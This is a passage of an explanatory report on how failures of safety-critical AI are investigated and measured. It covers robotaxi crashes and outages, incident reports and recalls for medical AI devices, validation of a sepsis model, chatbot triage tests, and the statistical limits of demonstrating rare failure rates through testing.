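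Cruise also mishandled its response to the crash. At first it told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune (2024) described. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as the company acknowledged. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

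The two commissioned reports are unusually detailed and severely criticise Cruise's leadership, but both excluded safety engineering and operational safety from their scope. Smith (2024), a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's.

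The NTSB's task is to find causes and recommend changes, not to assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It could therefore examine staffing decisions and state policy when it investigated the Tempe crash. The Cruise reports, by contrast, mainly explain what the car did and who told what to whom, and an outside engineer had to draw out many of the safety lessons.

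### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police said no one was injured and that they suspected a system failure.

The police statement established nothing more about the cause. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer also said the doors could be opened but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic.

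For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), Wang interviewed a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, and customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Online videos showed other drivers running into the backs of stopped taxis.

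Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. This would explain why so many stopped together, and it fits the message in the taxi, but it was an outsider's opinion. By July, a Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presented the lost connection as fact and said it had triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made each car stop where it was. The commentary cited no source for this. A lost connection is the most plausible explanation, but it remains unofficial.

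Regulators reacted well before anyone published a full explanation. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars or expand to other cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended. Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze, but its *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* described an April order for local authorities to carry out inspections and strengthen oversight of road tests.

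The freeze lasted for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China was granting authorisations again. Two weeks earlier, according to 凤凰网, most of the Wuhan taxis were still under covers in car parks.

### When is a stopped car safe?

A smaller version of the problem had occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights over much of the city and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. By its count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

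Requests for help from self-driving cars can quickly overwhelm the workers who answer them. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, about 7 workers are busy, so a team of 10 can usually keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every 10 minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute and the team can answer only 10. Within a few minutes, hundreds of cars are waiting in the road, even though each is following a sensible rule.

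Both outages were common-cause failures. In San Francisco, the same power cut affected the cars, and they relied on the same team of remote workers. In Wuhan, they probably shared a connection to Baidu's servers. An engineer who analysed one car at a time might reasonably have concluded that stopping was safe, since other drivers can go around it. But drivers and ambulances can't easily get around a hundred stationary taxis.

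Whether a stop is safe also depends on where the car stops, how long it stays there and whether the passengers can get out. Zhu argued that the Wuhan taxis should have pulled over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. That is sensible if a car has lost its connection but can still detect the road around it. In San Francisco in 2023, however, pulling over injured the pedestrian further. No single manoeuvre is always safe, so a developer has to show that the car can choose one that suits its situation, even when the problem involves its sensors or its connection.

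According to 凤凰网, a draft mandatory standard in China, completed on 16 June 2026, requires a self-driving system to use its onboard equipment to handle poor communication or a failure of remote assistance. Such a rule would address the suspected cause in Wuhan and part of Waymo's problem, but it would not have helped Cruise, whose car acted too quickly for remote workers to intervene.

### Looking for the triggers in advance

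Under ISO 21448, the car standard on functional insufficiencies, engineers should look for triggering conditions before they cause a crash. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to find as many of the unknown hazardous ones as possible. The four cases show how an insufficiency and its trigger combine to cause a failure.

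| Case | Insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | The software forgets an object's movement when its label changes | A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
| San Francisco, 2023 | The software misjudges a collision when it loses sight of the person | A pedestrian close to the bumper, where the car's body blocks the lidar |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Cars need remote confirmation at some dark traffic lights | A power cut across much of the city |
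| Wuhan, 2026 (if the press account is right) | Cars stop in their lane when they lose the connection | A network fault that affects the whole fleet |

A tester could easily find only the first condition by driving around. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators had seen people crossing, but the company had no step that turned this experience into a requirement for the software. The other three are rare enough that engineers would probably have to find them by analysis and then recreate them in a simulator or on a test track.

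*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), by Markus Borg and colleagues, gives an example of such requirements. SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system, run in a simulator, that is designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. Its main safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" rules out needless braking, as in ISO's example of the misread road sign.

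The researchers then derived requirements for the machine-learning part, which may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. The camera takes 10 images a second, so an isolated miss does little harm. Seven misses in a row would be more dangerous, since a car at 44 mph travels about 14 metres in that time. An average miss rate doesn't distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones, so the researchers also required that, in 99% of runs of five images, the system miss a pedestrian no more than once.

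Borg and colleagues published both the software and its full safety case, which is rare. They deliberately kept the operating context minimal and drew their evidence from simulation, so the safety case doesn't support any conclusion about a real car on a city street.

### Safety cases for whole vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly by Koopman, requires a safety case for the whole self-driving vehicle. It lists subjects the case has to cover, and for each one the company must either provide an argument or explain why it doesn't apply. The list makes it harder to overlook something like a collision in the next lane, though a company can still give a weak answer. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for performance.

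*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top-level claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, those from its driving behaviour and those from daily operation. It also expects to update the safety case as it gains experience. The 2025 power cut shows why daily operation needs its own part of the case, since the number of remote workers has nothing to do with how well a car drives. Waymo has published this method and a good deal of safety research, but not a complete safety case with all its evidence, so outsiders can assess the method much better than the results of applying it.

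The law has often required much less. When the Tempe crash happened, the national regulator's policy listed 12 safety topics and invited companies to publish a self-assessment. Companies did not have to submit one, and the regulator did not approve those it received. Arizona required no safety information from companies that tested with a person in the car. For cars without one, it required a written statement of compliance but had no process for checking it. The NTSB recommended that companies be required to submit an assessment and that the regulator evaluate it.

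Early in 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, and a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed a similar requirement.

A legal duty to write a safety case does not ensure that anyone thinks hard about safety. Habli and colleagues recall the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed highlighted how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. Uber could have written in a safety case that an attentive operator would take over in an emergency, but a reviewer would have needed to ask how Uber knew its operators were attentive.

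### Safer on average

Investigations concentrate on failures, so they are little help in comparing how often self-driving cars and human drivers crash. In 2025, Waymo researchers made that comparison using 56.7 million miles of driverless travel and estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo's own staff carried it out, and the number of serious crashes was small, so the 85% figure is much less certain than it looks. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars and the places where they drove.

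Such comparisons need mileage as well as crash counts. Pan and colleagues show this for *disengagements*, in which a test car leaves self-driving mode. Using Californian records from December 2017 to November 2019, they found that ranking four companies by total disengagements gave a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Cruise's rate per mile fell significantly over those two years, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. Four years later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road, a hazard that testers had probably never met and that had little to do with the falling disengagement rate.

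A driverless fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that nobody should accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance and a driverless fleet would injure 15. That difference is a strong reason to allow the fleet on the road. But if 3 of the 15 were hurt because cars moved off with someone underneath, the company should still fix that fault, because it could do so without losing the fleet's other benefits.

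An average can also hide who bears the risk. If most of the improvement comes from fewer collisions between cars, passengers may be safer while people crossing the road with a bicycle or a wheelchair face more danger than before. Waymo's figures for pedestrians as a group are reassuring, but they do not separate out people who look or move differently from most. Injury rates also do not count ambulances delayed by stationary taxis blocking the street. A regulator can use the overall crash rate to decide whether a fleet should be allowed on the road, but also needs investigations of particular failures to decide what the company must fix.

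## How are failures of medical AI analysed?

People who study failures of medical AI rely mainly on incident reports, product recalls, independent studies in hospitals, and controlled tests on written cases. They rarely have anything like the second-by-second record of the Tempe crash, or a measure of use, like miles driven, to compare with the number of failures.

### Incident reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and in that time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports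 arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, found at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change.

According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, which Reuters could not verify. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

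The rise from 8 reports to 100 does not give a failure rate, because the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons had used TruDi in 8,000 operations before the change and 100,000 after it, there would be 1 report per 1,000 operations in both periods. If they had used it in 8,000 operations in each period, the rate would have risen more than twelvefold. Almost every count of AI incidents has the same problem.

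The count of failures is also unreliable. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, and it sometimes receives several about one incident. A lawsuit may prompt hospitals to report events they would once have ignored. But failures go unreported when nobody notices them.

Even a proven rise in the rate would not show that AI was the cause. Acclarent has said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors were about the instrument's location, which may depend on a different part of the system. An investigator would need the data from each operation to find out which part was at fault.

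The same problem affects AI devices in general. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may have involved something as simple as a broken cable. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed but declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't easily check its conclusion.

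Incident reports are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them. One well-documented case of a surgeon working from a wrong position would justify adding that hazard to the analysis of every similar device.

### Recalls

A recall is usually stronger evidence than a report, because the manufacturer has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, for a total of 182. Manufacturers mostly attributed the recalls to devices producing wrong results.

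| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. About 97% of the AI devices went their first year without a recall, and 92% went five years without one.

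Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective test on patients. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that manufacturers of AI devices cite earlier products that had no AI.

Lee and colleagues therefore examined whether the FDA's public summaries mentioned any clinical validation, either on stored patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of those without it were recalled.

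Validation may have caught defects before sale, or careful companies may both validate their products and build them better. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI devices, also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. That is possible, but listed companies probably also sell to more hospitals, and a defect is more likely to be found in a device that thousands of doctors use. The study counted recalled units, not scans or patients, so it also lacks a denominator that reflects how much the devices were used.

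Recall data also omit software updates that fix a fault but aren't labelled as recalls. The researchers propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Either would add to the work of the agency's already stretched reviewers. Agency insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for medical AI devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The US health department says that the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

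### Independent validation in hospitals

Hospital records can supply the missing denominator for failure rates, because they include the patients for whom nothing went wrong. The best-known example involves a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive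 model* cites past research on admitted patients in which the model, at standard settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic's results differed from the Michigan team's because the two measured accuracy differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. One of the Michigan researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team used a clinical definition and a different time of onset. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This exclusion matters because the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by reflecting their suspicion.

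*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results varied this much, a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's result.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To make the comparison fair, they set the alert threshold for each health system at the level that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

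| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. Even so, most of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis, because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth, 10,000 visits would include about 180 cases of sepsis. The model would catch 108 of them and miss 72, while raising about 390 false alarms. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore correct ones, so Wong and colleagues recommend ways to silence repeated alerts.

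The last row of the table shows a less obvious limit. Early scores are erratic, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this excluded nearly a third of the sepsis cases, so the AUROC of 0.82 does not apply to some of the patients who became ill fastest.

The study's method of identifying sepsis could also make the new version look better than it is. It counted an infection as suspected when doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. But sepsis rates stayed close to past levels at all four sites, so the effect was probably small. In the cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. This lead time is encouraging, but patients benefit only if staff act on the warning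 and the earlier treatment helps.

Independent validation seems to have worked well here, though slowly. The second version addressed the main criticisms of the first. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### Controlled tests of chatbots

Researchers can't easily check a public chatbot against hospital records, because its users are mostly at home and their conversations are private. Researchers can instead write *vignettes*, which are invented cases that each describe a patient. Doctors decide in advance what the right advice would be for each one, so the researchers know exactly how many questions they asked and how many answers were wrong.

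OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its *triage*, or advice on how urgently a person needs care, in *Nature Medicine*. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 variations, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians independently assigned the correct levels of urgency. The chatbot did well in the two middle levels but overstated the urgency in 65% of non-urgent cases and understated it in 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers work, said the chatbot handled textbook emergencies correctly.

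According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research but that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. OpenAI also said that it keeps updating the model.

A follow-up study partly supports the first objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the emergency figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes. These four describe either a severe asthma attack or *diabetic ketoacidosis*, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each was tested in 16 variations, and 33 of the 64 answers (52%) were not urgent enough. The chatbot got 28 of 32 answers wrong for asthma but only 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis, so the average describes neither condition well. It is even less reliable as an estimate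 for heart attacks, strokes or other emergencies.

The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters, use only the information given and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

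| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

The free-text answers were often better than their scores suggest. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. Two language models converted each answer into one of the four levels, and they often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe. She also disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

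Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. The format clearly affected the results, but the study can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Only one doctor reviewed the answers, and the models still often failed to send the asthma patient to emergency care.

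In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated a mental health emergency as less urgent than it was in 23 answers, and they reported high confidence every time. But they reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so a user would learn almost nothing about a rating's accuracy from the confidence reported with it.

Each message in the psychiatric test contained all the facts needed for the right answer. Real patients leave things out, misunderstand questions and may not follow the advice. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that a UK study with a different design found that general chatbots triaged users wrongly most of the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripted conversations in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive prepared answers. That would be a fairer test, though it would still leave out the mistakes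 real patients make.

### Building the analysis into approval and use

Manufacturers of medical devices are supposed to look for failures before patients encounter them. ISO 14971, the main international standard for this, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A manufacturer first describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards and estimates their risks. It reduces unacceptable risks through safer design if possible, then through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through warnings and training. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale.

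One common way to estimate the probability of harm is to multiply two others:

P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, given that situation).

Suppose 1 in 10,000 discharge lists contains a severe error when it reaches the patient, and 1 in 20 of those errors causes serious injury. The probability of serious injury is then 1 in 200,000 per list, so a hospital group that issues 100,000 lists a year would expect one such injury every two years. The standard does not specify whether that rate is acceptable, so the manufacturer has to set its own criteria. If the manufacturer can't estimate a probability, which is common for software, it has to consider the possible consequences instead.

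England also requires safety cases for health software. One National Health Service standard, DCB0129, applies to the software's manufacturer, and another, DCB0160, applies to the hospital or other health organisation that uses it. Both organisations must write a clinical safety case report and keep a *hazard log*, which records the hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Each must also appoint a registered clinician with training in risk management as its clinical safety officer.

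In the warfarin case, where the dose changed after the pharmacist's approval, the manufacturer can make the approval lapse whenever the record changes. The hospital has to make sure that a pharmacist is available to approve the list again and that nurses don't hand out an earlier printout. If only one of the two organisations wrote a safety case, it could easily leave out the other's part.

A safety case can become outdated when a model changes. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device, which discourages frequent improvements to AI. The FDA therefore accepts *predetermined change control plans*, and issued final guidance on them in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer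 can make those changes without a new application each time.

For example, the manufacturer of software that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release an update only if it still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover brain scans, because reading those would be a new use. Such a plan is much harder to follow if the software relies on a general-purpose model that another company can change without notice. The manufacturer would need to keep using a fixed version of the model or test every new one before it was used on patients.

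### Where chatbots fall outside the rules

These rules mostly depend on what a product is for. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease, and European and British law take a similar approach. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew reported. The FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product, so a disclaimer alone does not decide whether the product is a device. But a general-purpose chatbot can answer many medical questions without its developer ever applying for device approval.

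More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). The three systems described above usually don't cover a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home. The developer has no duty to follow ISO 14971 for a product that is not a medical device, and a change control plan applies only to a device that the FDA has authorised. The English standards cover software for health and care services, not conversations between members of the public and a general chatbot. However, an English hospital that builds the same model into its own triage service must write a safety case for that service.

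In the United States, some software for professionals also falls outside device regulation. One exemption covers certain tools that recommend a treatment, provided that a clinician can independently review the reasons for the recommendation. The discharge-list software might qualify, depending on its design, even though a busy pharmacist can accept a wrong suggestion without checking it.

The developer of a chatbot outside these rules can count the uses but has no dependable count of the harm, which is the opposite of the problem facing the investigators of TruDi. If 1 answer in 100,000 were dangerously wrong and each of the 40 million people asked one question, there would be 400 dangerous answers a day. The people who received them might never realise the advice was wrong, and no hospital would have to report it.

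## How much can testing show about rare failures?

A hospital can count failures far more easily than the developer of a public chatbot, because it controls its own process. Before using its discharge system on patients, the hypothetical hospital could run the records of 1,000 past patients through it, have the pharmacist check each draft as usual, and ask specialists to look for severe errors in the approved lists. Even if they find none, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that lets through an average of 1 severe error per 1,000 lists has a 37% chance of showing none in such a test.

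### From no failures to an upper bound

If every list has the same probability p of a severe error, and errors on different lists are independent, the chance that n lists are all free of them is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the *95% upper bound*:

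(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 1,000 lists with no failures, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000. The 95% is how often the method produces a bound that is above the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate is below this particular bound, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

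If the hospital finds one severe error in the test, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the left-hand side, and the bound rises to about 4.74/n. The last column of the table assumes that the wards discharge 40 patients a day and that the hospital tests only on new patients.

| Claimed error rate | Lists needed with no severe error | Lists needed with one | Time for a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
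| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 11 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 2 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 205 years |

The hospital has to choose a row and a column in advance. If it plans for 29,956 lists, finds an error and continues to 47,400, a system exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to almost 8%.

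A system that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. The invented system lets through exactly 1 severe error per 10,000 lists, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 lists without one. A system with half that error rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74% of the time. To have a good chance of demonstrating an error rate by testing, a hospital needs a system whose true rate is much lower.

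### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without killing anyone. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

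The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. That standard would cut the required distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would then have an even chance of passing, and a slightly less safe one would pass almost as often.

Kalra and Paddock call the 275 million miles a "theoretical lower bound" because a real fleet will eventually kill someone. They also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer fleet would need even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

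At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a few million miles can be enough to measure an injury rate. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles could therefore support a comparison of injury rates, but they show very little about deaths. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares RAND's estimates with those of two companies. Mobileye estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to show a 99.9% improvement on human drivers, and Volvo estimated 5 billion to show a 50% improvement. The paper objects that all three relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism is fair for the larger figures, but it does not apply to RAND's 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for zero failures.

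### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is far more demanding. Showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without such an error, equivalent to about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a 10-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. With 10 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

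Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how quickly a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the requirement only after 23 repairs. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

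Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. The discharge system qualifies, since a language model could draft 30,000 lists from old records in about a day. But they also pointed out that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a specialist needs 10 minutes per list, judging 29,956 lists would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. The hospital would need fewer lists if it measured the model and the pharmacist separately, but it would then have to know how often their mistakes coincide.

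Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit in the same year. They showed that someone who has seen a system run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". For the hospital, a claim of 1 in 1,000 is easy to test and a claim of 1 in 10,000 is expensive to test, but testing alone cannot support a claim of 1 in a million.

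### When the trials do not fit the formula

Even the modest claims depend on assumptions that can easily be false for AI systems. One is that the test cases resemble real use. For example, 2% of the hospital's patients might be on dialysis, which changes the right dose of many drugs, and the test might leave them out. If the system makes a severe error in 1 of 20,000 lists for other patients but 1 of 200 for dialysis patients, the test will give an estimate of about 0.5 errors per 10,000 lists. The true rate is 1.5, which is above the target, and testing more patients who are not on dialysis would not reveal it.

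A change in wording that looks trivial to a person can greatly change how often a language model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from a small Llama model was about 1 in 7 million, but for the worst rewording it was about 1 in 700. Nobody has shown that models are equally sensitive to the wording of medication lists, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a failure rate measured at one hospital will hold at another where doctors write their notes differently.

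Dependence between trials is easier to overlook, because it makes a test look larger than it is. The Princeton study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks and ran each five times. An agent that succeeded in all 130 runs would seem to have a failure rate below 2.3%. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information, and 26 successes support only a rate below 11%. Repeated runs are useful for comparing agents, which was the study's purpose, but they are a poor substitute for new tasks for bounding a failure rate.

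Pan and colleagues found a similar effect in Waymo's disengagement records. Disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

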